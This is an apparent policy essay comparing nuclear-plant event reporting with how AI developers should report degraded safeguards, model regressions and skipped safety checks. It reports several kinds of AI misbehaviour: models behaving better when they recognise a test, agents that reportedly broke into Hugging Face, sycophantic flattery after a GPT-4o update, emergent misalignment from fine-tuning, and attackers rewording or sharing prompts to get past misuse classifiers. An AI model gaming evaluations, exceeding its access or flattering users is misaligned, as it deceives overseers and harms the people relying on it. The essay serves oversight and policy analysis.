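A trigger set at 12 misses would seldom produce a false alarm, but if the true miss rate had doubled to 1 per cent, a test of 1,000 prompts would reach 12 misses only about 30 per cent of the time. With 5,000 prompts and a trigger at 39 misses, the chance of a false alarm is about the same, and the test catches a doubling about 95 per cent of the time. A rule that sets a threshold without a minimum number of prompts therefore lets a company avoid reports by testing less.

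Even if a classifier misses nothing in 3,000 prompts, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent would still miss nothing in 3,000 prompts about 5 per cent of the time. To claim a miss rate below 0.01 per cent with the same confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 prompts without a miss.

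Whether a degraded safeguard is reportable also depends on who has to prove what. A developer that tests 3,000 prompts can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 0.5 per cent if it finds at most 8 misses, or above 0.5 per cent if it finds at least 23. With 9 to 22 misses, it can conclude neither.

A sensible rule would make developers prove the claim before relying on the safeguard, so 9 misses would be too many at launch. After launch, an ambiguous result could start an evaluation with a deadline. If the evaluation ended without reasonable assurance that the claim still held, the developer would treat the safeguard as degraded. Developers wouldn't have to report every ambiguous test immediately, but they couldn't leave the question open indefinitely.

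Even a well-designed test produces false alarms if a company runs it often enough. A developer that tests fifty safeguards every week runs 2,600 tests a year. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the developer can expect 26 false alarms a year. A regulator that received that many mistaken reports from every large company would probably stop reading them carefully. The NRC once had a similar excess of reports, when it collected hundreds of trivial notices about emergency communications.

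Repeating a failed test with new prompts prevents most false alarms. If the developer reports only when a safeguard fails twice in a row, the expected number of false alarms falls to about one every four years. But a degraded safeguard may pass the repeat by luck. If a single test detects a doubling 95 per cent of the time, two in a row will both detect it about 91 per cent of the time. For the test of 1,000 prompts, the detection rate falls from 30 per cent to 9 per cent.

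Repeats also let a company hide a bad result. Suppose the second test of 1,000 prompts finds 6 misses. That looks normal, so a company might discard the first result as a fluke. But the two tests together found 18 misses where 10 were expected, and a healthy classifier would have only about a 1.4 per cent chance of at least that many misses in a single test of 2,000 prompts. Developers should have to decide in advance how many repeats they will run, and keep all the results.

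Nuclear plants already have a reporting threshold for repeated diesel generator failures. Watts Bar Unit 2 must report within 30 days if the same generator has four or more valid failures in its last 25 demands. A generator with a 5 per cent chance of failing on each demand would reach that threshold by chance about 3 per cent of the time. A single failure still makes the generator inoperable and requires repair, but does not by itself trigger the special report. Developers could likewise fix a safeguard's individual misses as they find them and report when there are too many to explain by chance.

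### Four possible triggers

Reporting a change in a rate rather than a single event has some precedent. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and variations of them. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events but poorly for harms that build up gradually. Gomez and colleagues point to banks, which monitor fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Their proposal concerns harm to users rather than failing safeguards, but the method would suit a safeguard that is never perfect. They also warn that a threshold is useless if companies define the metric differently or don't collect the data.

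The simplest trigger is a fixed rate, such as requiring a report whenever a classifier for a particular hazard misses more than 1 per cent of dangerous requests. A company can't avoid this by making a modest promise, but it can choose easy prompts or a lenient grader, so the regulator would have to specify those too. A fixed rate also excludes large declines in performance that stay within the limit. A classifier whose miss rate rose from 0.05 per cent to 0.9 per cent would miss eighteen times as many dangerous requests and still not be reportable. If the test prompts are old, the developer may have trained the classifier on similar ones, which can make the measured miss rate lower than the real one.

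A second option is to require a report when the miss rate rises by a set amount over a baseline, such as when it doubles. This catches the rise from 0.05 to 0.9 per cent whatever the company promised. A company could game the rule by recording a poor baseline on unusually hard prompts, or by constantly updating the baseline. If the miss rate rose 10 per cent every month and the company compared each month only with the last, it would never have to report, even though the rate would triple in a year. The baseline should therefore stay fixed at the figure that supported the safety case.

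Because the old prompts stay the same, staff can use them to check whether the classifier has changed, but not whether its users have. When the developer adds harder prompts, the miss rate may jump even though nothing has broken, so staff would need to run both sets side by side for a while.

Loss of coverage is the easiest of the four to measure. Suppose the classifier still misses only 0.5 per cent of the dangerous requests it sees, but 2 per cent of all traffic bypasses it because of a configuration error. If dangerous requests are spread evenly through the traffic, the overall miss rate is

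$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.005 \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 per cent, five times the credited rate. A test that sends prompts straight to the classifier would find nothing wrong. The developer can instead compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the classifier screened, which requires no test prompts.

Companies can still distort a coverage figure by averaging it over a long period. A classifier that was off for everyone for three days has still covered more than 99 per cent of the year's traffic. A rule should therefore count both how long an outage lasted and how much traffic it affected. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets similar thresholds for computer failures at financial companies, including 10 per cent of users and a duration of 24 hours. For a safeguard against biological weapons, 24 hours seems too long, and the one hour that Watts Bar has to restore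 its containment may be a better model. The share of traffic can also understate the risk if the unscreened part comes from a service where dangerous requests are unusually common.

The last trigger is a broken claim in the safety case. It fits the idea of a credited safeguard and covers things that a miss rate doesn't, such as how quickly staff can stop a model. As with Ortega's rule, though, a company can avoid reports by promising little. If its classifier misses 0.5 per cent of dangerous requests, it could claim only that the classifier misses less than 5 per cent, and then report nothing while the miss rate rose almost tenfold. The claim that a classifier misses fewer than 0.5 per cent of dangerous requests "on our test set" can also remain true for years after the test set has stopped resembling real use.

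The table applies the triggers to five cases. It assumes a fixed limit of 1 per cent, a baseline trigger at double the original miss rate, and a coverage trigger after one hour. It also assumes that the tests exactly measure the classifier's response to the test prompts.

| What happens | Fixed rate | Drop from baseline | Loss of coverage | Broken claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company claims 0.5%; the miss rate rises from 0.4% to 1.2% | Report | Report | No report | Report |
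| The company claims 0.5%; the miss rate rises from 0.05% to 0.4% | No report | Report | No report | No report |
| The company claims 5%; the miss rate rises from 0.5% to 3% | Report | Report | No report | No report |
| The company claims 0.5% across all traffic; 2% of traffic bypasses the classifier for a day | No report if tests go straight to the classifier | No report if tests go straight to the classifier | Report | Report, if the company notices the bypass |
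| The company claims 0.5%; tests still show 0.4%, but users' new phrasing gets through 3% of the time | No report | No report | No report | The claim is false, but the tests don't reveal it |

No single trigger covers every row, so a rule would probably need more than one. A broken claim and a loss of coverage are the best grounds for a mandatory report, since both mean the protection isn't what the developer said it was. A drop from the baseline is a better reason to start an evaluation than to require a report, because the classifier in the second row may still be good enough. But if the developer's claim is far weaker than the safeguard's performance at launch, the drop should be reportable too. Otherwise the company in the third row avoids a report by promising little. Fixed rates make most sense for a few extreme hazards where a regulator is willing to specify the test.

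In the last row, the safeguard is failing even though every measurement is correct. Developers can reduce this risk by regularly comparing their test prompts with the misuse found through account monitoring and adding whatever is missing. A safety case could also give each test set an expiry date. If that date passed without a new set, the developer would no longer have reasonable assurance that the claim was true, whatever the latest score.

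## Should a loss of safe behaviour after a model update be reported?

A safeguard can also get worse because its developer changed it. If an update makes a released model behave less safely than the developer claimed in its safety argument, the developer should report it, even if the cause lay outside the model and the developer quickly reversed the change. A regression (a loss of performance from one version to the next) that testers catch before release mostly belongs in the developer's own records. The hardest cases involve models that customers or strangers have altered, because the developer may never see those models.

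### Why safety training weakens

Safety training adjusts the same weights that store a model's knowledge and style, so later training for another goal, such as better code or a warmer tone, can undo some of it. So can fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a chosen set of examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) examined this after Meta had released its Llama models and OpenAI had begun letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. It found that even common, harmless datasets weakened safety training, though less than malicious ones did.

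Other changes involve no training. The system prompt gives a model standing instructions before the user's message, and one new line in it can affect every answer. Compression saves money by storing the weights less precisely or using fewer of them. Routing sends some requests to a different model, perhaps a cheaper one with weaker safety training. *SafeStart* (2026) deals with models built from many sub-networks, called experts, that use only a few for each token. Operators can save money by using even fewer, and the study treats the resulting loss of safety as an overlooked drawback. If a company makes any of these changes after testing the model, the test results no longer apply to the system its users get.

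### What the experiments found

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects, as Dung and Mai describe. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

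The 2026 study also tested an explanation on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. It identified a pattern of internal activity, roughly a kind of character, that was already present before fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. If this holds for other models, a model could pass its tests while already containing the behaviour that a later update brings out.

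Larger models are vulnerable too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. The damage varies by question, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Developers might eventually use such predictions to decide what to retest.

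These experiments mostly used deliberately bad training data, so they show that damage can spread but not how often ordinary updates cause it. Comparisons of successive models give more direct evidence of how often that happens, but their results conflict.

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated search for attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The share of attacks that produced harmful answers was 21.3 per cent for Gemma 1, 19.0 for Gemma 2, 33.7 for Gemma 3 and 12.3 for Gemma 4. Mitra ran the search only three times per model and claims no statistical significance, but Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. It also did worst on 400 plain requests made without the search. Gemma 3 was the first generation to handle images, and Mitra suspects that the redesign disturbed its safety training, though other changes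 could explain the result.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four commercial models, and later their successors, on the same 726 adversarial prompts. Human raters found harmful answers more often from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 than from Claude Sonnet 3.5, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models improved modestly. Claude was still the safest family. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, so some of the increase in harmful answers may be a side effect of making them more helpful.

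By contrast, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that behaviour stayed fairly stable within model families. Across several generations, Llama models complied with less than 0.12 per cent of harmful requests on ToxiGen, a test about hateful language. But a test of one kind of harm can easily miss a regression in another. From Gemma 1 to Gemma 2, the overall rate of successful attacks fell slightly, but the rate for misinformation rose from 7.4 to 16.7 per cent.

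The choice of measure can reverse the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) followed models through several rounds of fine-tuning on an ordinary dataset. As training went on, the smallest Llama model complied with more of the test requests, but the share of its answers judged harmful fell, so a company could describe the same update as a loss or a gain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that weakened refusal and emergent misalignment are different failures. If a model keeps refusing to help with weapons but starts giving reckless advice to people who asked an innocent question, a safety case that contains only a claim about refusals will still be true.

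### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this behaviour raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

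The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training favoured answers that people liked. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good scores and launched the model, a decision it later called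 wrong.

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that users complained about the tone. By Sunday OpenAI could see from feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had some form of the update for about five days. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the scores looked good, and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

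### The instructions that broke Grok

xAI's Grok chatbot answers people publicly on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the failure to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code that ran before the bot and unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones the company no longer meant to use. These led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X even when they were extremist, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

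The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt. Wccftech quotes the company as calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

That explanation may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 12 July, xAI's owner Elon Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. Both accounts could be partly right, since a bad instruction does more damage in a model that readily follows it. A reporting rule limited to changes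 in a model's weights would not have covered the cause xAI gave.

### How a nuclear plant screens a change

Nuclear plants replace equipment and rewrite procedures too. Under 10 CFR 50.59, published in eCFR as *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a licensee needs the NRC's approval before making a change only if the change requires new technical specifications or meets one of eight criteria. Four of these cover "more than a minimal increase" in how often an accident happens, how likely safety equipment is to malfunction, or how bad the consequences of either would be. Two cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The other two cover changes that exceed or alter a design limit for a fission product barrier, and departures from the approved method of analysis.

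A licensee that decides a change needs no approval must write down why. At least every 24 months, it must also send the NRC a brief description of each such change and a summary of its evaluation. The NRC therefore learns about changes that caused no trouble. Neither OpenAI nor xAI had to disclose such changes to anyone.

Some of this would transfer well to AI. The nuclear definition of a change includes how a plant controls a safety function, so an AI version could cover system prompts, routing and the code that assembles instructions. The question about new kinds of malfunction might have helped with GPT-4o, because someone would have had to write down how rewarding the model for pleasing users could go wrong, whether or not a test for it existed.

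The NRC's staff recognised in 1997 that comparing results from two methods of analysis doesn't show what a change did. The plant has to use the same valid method to analyse its condition before and after the change. For a model update, that means giving the old and new versions the same prompts and having the same grader mark the answers.

Requiring approval for updates is harder, because no AI regulator has an approved safety analysis to compare them with, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The NRC itself wants to give plants more freedom. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let them use risk calculations to show that an increase in risk is minimal, and change analysis methods without prior approval if they have an approved programme for checking models. The agency hoped to have a final version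 ready for the Commission's review around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. AI developers have no comparable risk calculation, so a written screening of each update by the company, with regular summaries to the regulator, seems more realistic than requiring approval.

### What would count as expected wear?

The nuclear exception for normal wear has a narrow legal basis, and the NRC adopted it so that the single-cause ground would cover events of wider significance. The exception makes sense for a gasket, which deteriorates at a roughly known rate until the plant replaces it. A model's weights don't wear out, so a stored copy will behave next year much as it does today. Most losses of safe behaviour follow from something a person did.

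Some variation in test results is unavoidable because the chips' calculations aren't exactly reproducible. *SafeStart* ran seven unchanged models repeatedly on 472 harmful requests, shuffling the order, and the share of harmful answers moved by up to 2.75 percentage points, or about 13 requests. A change of that size after an update may therefore mean nothing, at least on a test like this one. The total can also stay the same despite a real problem, for example if 30 requests that used to get safe answers now get harmful ones and 30 others have improved. Developers should look at which requests changed, particularly if the new failures all concern one hazard.

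Besides this noise, "expected" could cover a loss that the developer predicted in writing before the update. A company might, for example, accept slightly weaker refusals in exchange for fewer refusals of harmless requests. It wouldn't need to report a loss within its prediction unless the loss broke a claim in the safety case. Without that exception, companies would predict large losses to avoid reporting them.

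Under 10 CFR 50.59, a licensee measures each change against a safety analysis that already includes earlier changes, so small increases in risk can accumulate. A model updated every three weeks could have 17 apparently minimal losses of safe behaviour in a year, which is another reason to keep the baseline fixed.

### Who would know, and who should report?

A regression that testers catch before release does not need an urgent report, because nobody has relied on the weaker model. Usually only the developer and any outside testers with early access know about the regression. The developer could include it in a regular summary, although the nuclear interval of 24 months would be too long for products that change this quickly. If the developer still plans to release the model, it should first revise the safety case.

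But "before release" needs a strict definition. OpenAI's comparison test had already exposed real users to the sycophantic model. Staff may also have used a new model as an agent on company systems, where its safety training was a credited safeguard. And a fault found in one model, such as a bad reward signal, may affect older models that are still in service. The ordinary reporting duty should apply in all these cases.

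After release, users may notice a problem first, but each sees only a few conversations. Outside researchers can repeat a fixed set of prompts, as Ford and colleagues did, but that team had only the companies' public interfaces and couldn't tell whether training, a filter or something else had caused a change. The developer has the old version, the usage records and the list of what it altered, so it should make the report. Users and researchers need somewhere to send their evidence. The developer should still have to report after withdrawing the update, just as a nuclear plant must still report a degraded containment after repairing it. If another company runs the model in its own product and changes the system prompt or routing, that company may be the only one that knows, so it should report or at least tell the developer.

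When a customer fine-tunes a model that the developer hosts, the developer can run its standard safety tests before the customer starts using it. The customer knows what the model is for, but probably can't test whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Screening the training data isn't enough, because harmless data can weaken safety training, and the same insecure code had very different effects depending on how the researchers presented it. If one customer's model fails the tests, the developer can refuse to run it and has nothing to report. But the developer should report a pattern of ordinary fine-tuning removing protections that its safety case depends on.

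Nuclear rules let plants avoid duplicate reports when a supplier's product is defective. 10 CFR Part 21 requires plants and their suppliers to report defects in safety-related components. According to the NRC's *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*, a plant that evaluates and reports a defect under the event-reporting rules has also met its Part 21 duty. The NRC now posts event reports that identify manufacturing defects capable of causing a loss of safety function, so that other plants can learn from them. Similarly, a customer that traced a failure to the original model could file one report covering both itself and the developer, and the regulator could alert the model's other customers.

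The publisher of an open-weight model can't see what people do to their copies. Someone who deliberately removes the safety training is unlikely to report it, and a regulator would learn little from the report, because everyone already knows that this is possible. The publisher can still be responsible for what it claimed. If its safety case relied on safety training surviving fine-tuning, and a researcher shows that it doesn't, the publisher should report that the claim was wrong, even though it can't recall the model. A company that offers an altered copy to the public can test the version it runs, and should report when that version loses a safeguard that the company's own safety argument relies on.

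## Should a skipped or late safety check be reported?

Testers can catch a regression before release only if they run the tests. Under the nuclear rules, a plant that runs a safety test late doesn't have to report the delay if the equipment passes. That exemption would suit routine repeat tests of AI safeguards, but not a check that a developer promised to complete before releasing a model.

### How a nuclear plant handles a missed test

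A plant's technical specifications set an interval for each surveillance test. One test checks that the control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, still move freely. The NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors give 92 days as a typical interval for this test and allow a plant to extend any regular interval by a quarter, in this case to 115 days.

Suppose staff discover on day 130 that nobody has run the test. The plant must normally treat the rods as failing their limit after a missed test, which can force a shutdown. But it may put off that step for 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, to give staff time to run the test. The NRC counts this period from the discovery of the lapse, not from the day the test was due, so the plant has until day 222, about 2.4 times the normal interval. To use this delay, the plant must reasonably expect the rods to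 pass. If it waits more than 24 hours, it must also evaluate and manage the risk.

In 1987 the NRC's staff settled on a grace period of 24 hours, after considering how long the work takes and how much the delay matters for safety. A later version allowed 24 hours or the test interval, whichever was less. In *Missed Surveillance Requirements*, an industry group called the Technical Specification Task Force (TSTF) then proposed allowing whichever was longer and adding the risk evaluation. The current standard specifications follow that proposal.

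10 CFR 50.73 exempts a plant from filing a licensee event report if the event consisted solely of a late test and the equipment passes it. In an example from the NRC's guidelines, a plant finds after a ten-month refuelling outage that it has missed certain monthly tests. It does not have to file a report if the equipment passes them all. The NRC still expects the plant to record the lapse in its corrective action programme, an internal system for tracking and fixing problems, which the agency can audit.

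If the equipment fails the test, the plant has to work out how long it was broken. Unless there is firm evidence otherwise, the NRC assumes that the fault arose when it was found if the test was on time, or when the test was due if it was late. Suppose the rules allow a pump to be out of service for 7 days and then give the plant 8 hours to shut down. If the pump fails an on-time test and staff fix it the next day, the plant usually has nothing to report. If it fails a test that is 19 days overdue, the NRC presumes that the plant ran without it for 19 days, and the plant must report this. The grace period doesn't change this, because it only delays when staff must declare the pump inoperable.

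Whether a skipped or late check must be reported therefore depends on the condition of the equipment, and a plant that checks late loses the benefit of the doubt. The exception for administrative provisions is so broad that even a failure to lock the door to a high-radiation area is generally not reportable under this ground, though other rules may apply.

### What developers promised, and what happened

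The nearest AI counterparts to these tests are the evaluations and safeguards that developers promise in their published safety frameworks. The closest match to a late surveillance test is Anthropic's disclosure, when it announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It also said that standard techniques might have drawn slightly better performance from the model in some evaluations. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it responded by making the policy more flexible and promising to track compliance better. A nuclear plant would have entered the three-day delay in its corrective action programme. The weaker evaluations are more worrying, because a test that underestimates what a model can do may let it pass when it should not.

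Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, which summarises a model's testing and limitations, about three weeks later. Google described the release as experimental and said that it had already tested the model for safety. If so, the lapse was administrative, as nuclear rules use the term. But outsiders could not check this until the card appeared, which is a good reason not to treat publication as a formality. The dispute ended when Google published the card, without a finding from a regulator.

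A later dispute concerned whether Google needed to run a new check at all. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, and its score on a reasoning benchmark rose to 84.6 per cent, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google first said its Gemini 3 Pro evaluations applied, then added that it had run more tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The inference is plausible but unproven, and Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on these issues.

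The Midas Project also made the most serious of these allegations, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, treated the model as the company's first with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The watchdog said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken California's law, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

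*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

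OpenAI's two judgments about this model are hard to reconcile. It assumed the model had the cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the autonomy capability was absent even though it lacked a conclusive test for that too. Under the nuclear approach, a plant needs positive grounds for relying on an assumption about safety. Proxy tests and expert judgment could supply such grounds, but only if they were good enough, and nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for deciding whether they were.

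The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents, which ran on later models, reportedly worked independently for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics asked where the misalignment safeguards were. They also argued that the models had reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer the question about the Critical level and pointed to a review already under way.

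The February allegation still seems to be unresolved. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time. He sued OpenAI in November, but his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and focuses on the testing that led to the Hugging Face attack. It does allege that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. An OpenAI spokesperson replied in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

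In September the Midas Project made a second allegation. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to satisfy the law, OpenAI says it will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety documents for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and added that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

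The nuclear distinction helps here. For cyber offence, OpenAI published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra at the framework's highest level, so the missing tier may be little more than a missing label. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no assessment for loss of control, another of the four categories. If OpenAI didn't assess that risk in some other way, it skipped the check itself.

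### Why a late pass is worth less for a model

A valve that passes a late test very probably worked on the days before it, since a broken valve rarely starts working again without repair. The same reasoning applies to a model whose weights and surrounding software haven't changed since release. The comparison fails when the result is bad, because a model's safeguards are needed much more often than a valve. If a plant needs a particular valve in an emergency once in ten years, a two-week delay leaves about a 0.4 per cent chance that it will need the valve before the test. Users start sending requests to a new model within minutes, and some of those requests are dangerous. If the developer has published the weights, a bad result two weeks later comes too late to withdraw them.

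The grace period also requires a reasonable expectation that the check will be passed. A plant can base that expectation on years of results from the same equipment. A developer has much weaker grounds for a new model, particularly one it is releasing because it can do things its predecessor couldn't. So a grace period makes sense for the monthly retest of a classifier in service, but not for the first evaluation of a new model.

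A check done on time can still reveal a reportable failure if the result comes late. In one of the NRC's examples, a plant takes a charcoal sample from an air filter on time, sends it to a laboratory and keeps running. On day 20, the laboratory tells the plant that the filter is inadequate. The plant must report this because the filter had been inoperable for at least 20 days, and the limit was 7 days and 6 hours. A developer that releases a model while outside testers are still working is in the same position. If the testers find that a credited safeguard doesn't work, the developer should count the failure from the day of release.

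A test can also be done on time and still miss a fault. In another NRC example, workers assembled a standby component wrongly, and the test after the repair wasn't good enough to reveal the mistake. A later test did, and the plant had to report 30 days of inoperability despite the earlier pass. An AI evaluation is similarly misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves better during it. If a developer finds good evidence of this, for instance in the model's written reasoning, it should treat the evaluation as missed and any conclusion that rests on it as unsupported. However, the model may give no sign that this has happened. A rule that only required developers to run the test would give them an incentive not to examine the results closely.

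Incomplete tests need similar care. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one cyber benchmark on GPT-5.3-Codex because it had trouble adapting the benchmark to its systems. It disclosed this and rated the model High anyway, so the gap probably didn't matter, but it would have if OpenAI had used the result to argue that the model was safe.

### When the developer can change the promise

A nuclear plant does not have to report a breach of a specification that it has since revised. This exception is reasonable for nuclear plants because the NRC must approve the revision, but it would be dangerous in an AI rule. An AI developer could drop an inconvenient check from its framework, discover a month later that it had skipped the check while it was still required, and have nothing to report. An AI rule should therefore judge each release by the framework in force on the day of the release.

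Developers do rewrite their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Gallagher adds that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to comply with California's law, so its more detailed promises aren't legally binding.

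Some rewrites make a framework stricter. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began revising its Preparedness Framework and introduced monitoring that adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, says that staff can't proceed with training runs that don't meet the new requirements. A ban on changing frameworks would have blocked this revision too. Requiring companies to notify the regulator of each change, with reasons, seems better.

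### Should the lapse itself be reportable?

The best reason to require a report is that a company that never runs a test never learns that its safeguard has failed. If the duty to report depended only on the safeguard's condition, companies could avoid reporting by not testing. Nuclear plants can't do this for long, because a plant that still hasn't run the test when the grace period ends must declare the limit not met and act accordingly. No AI law has an equivalent rule. The nuclear exemption also assumes that the regulator can find the lapse in the plant's own records. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as intended to let companies design their practices while government verifies their claims, but the state is still working out how to do this.

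However, a duty to report every missed check would give companies another reason to promise little. Anthropic would have had to report its three-day delay, while a company with no schedule would never have a late check to report. California could set a minimum, but Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the open questions in its law. Staff might also rush a test to meet a deadline when three more days would have made it better.

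Such a duty might not have produced a report about GPT-5.3-Codex either. OpenAI believed its framework didn't require the safeguards, so by its own account it had nothing to report. Vague wording can also cause honest disagreement. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the Hugging Face models were at the Critical level on a plain reading of the definition, but accepted that the definition left room for dispute.

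A reasonable compromise would be for developers to log every late or skipped check and send the log to the regulator at regular intervals. They would also have to report a lapse separately and promptly if they released a model without a check that its safety argument relied on, or if they still hadn't done a repeat test by the end of a short grace period. If a safeguard failed a late test, the developer would have to report the failure anyway, and it would be presumed to date from when the test was due.

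Disputed promises need a different remedy, because a company won't report a breach that it doesn't think it has committed. A rule could require a developer to tell the regulator before release if it concludes that a safeguard in its framework doesn't apply to a new model, and to explain why. OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, but it published the card along with the model, when it was too late for anyone outside the company to object.

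## Does the comparison survive attackers who adapt?

The nuclear barrier rules deal mostly with equipment that wears out, breaks or was badly designed, so last year's failure rate is a fair guide to next year's. Past failures are a less reliable guide when people try to misuse an AI model, because they search for weak points and can repeat and share whatever works. The barrier rules still suit AI safeguards that fail by accident. Nuclear plants also plan for attackers, under separate security rules, and those are a better guide to safeguards that someone defeats on purpose.

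### What a miss rate leaves out

Suppose a misuse classifier misses 0.1 per cent of dangerous requests in a random test. If users send 10,000 such requests in ordinary wording, about 10 get through. But one user might keep rewording his request. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, he has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. A skilled attacker learns from his failures, so he may need far fewer attempts.

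An attacker gains only one answer if his successful wording was a fluke, but if it works every time, the classifier no longer protects against him, and he can share the wording with others. If 1,000 people each use it for ten dangerous requests, about 10,000 get through, rather than the 10 predicted from the test.

If a share $q$ of dangerous requests uses a bypass that always works, and the classifier misses a share $m$ of the rest, the overall miss rate is

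$$q + (1-q)\,m$$

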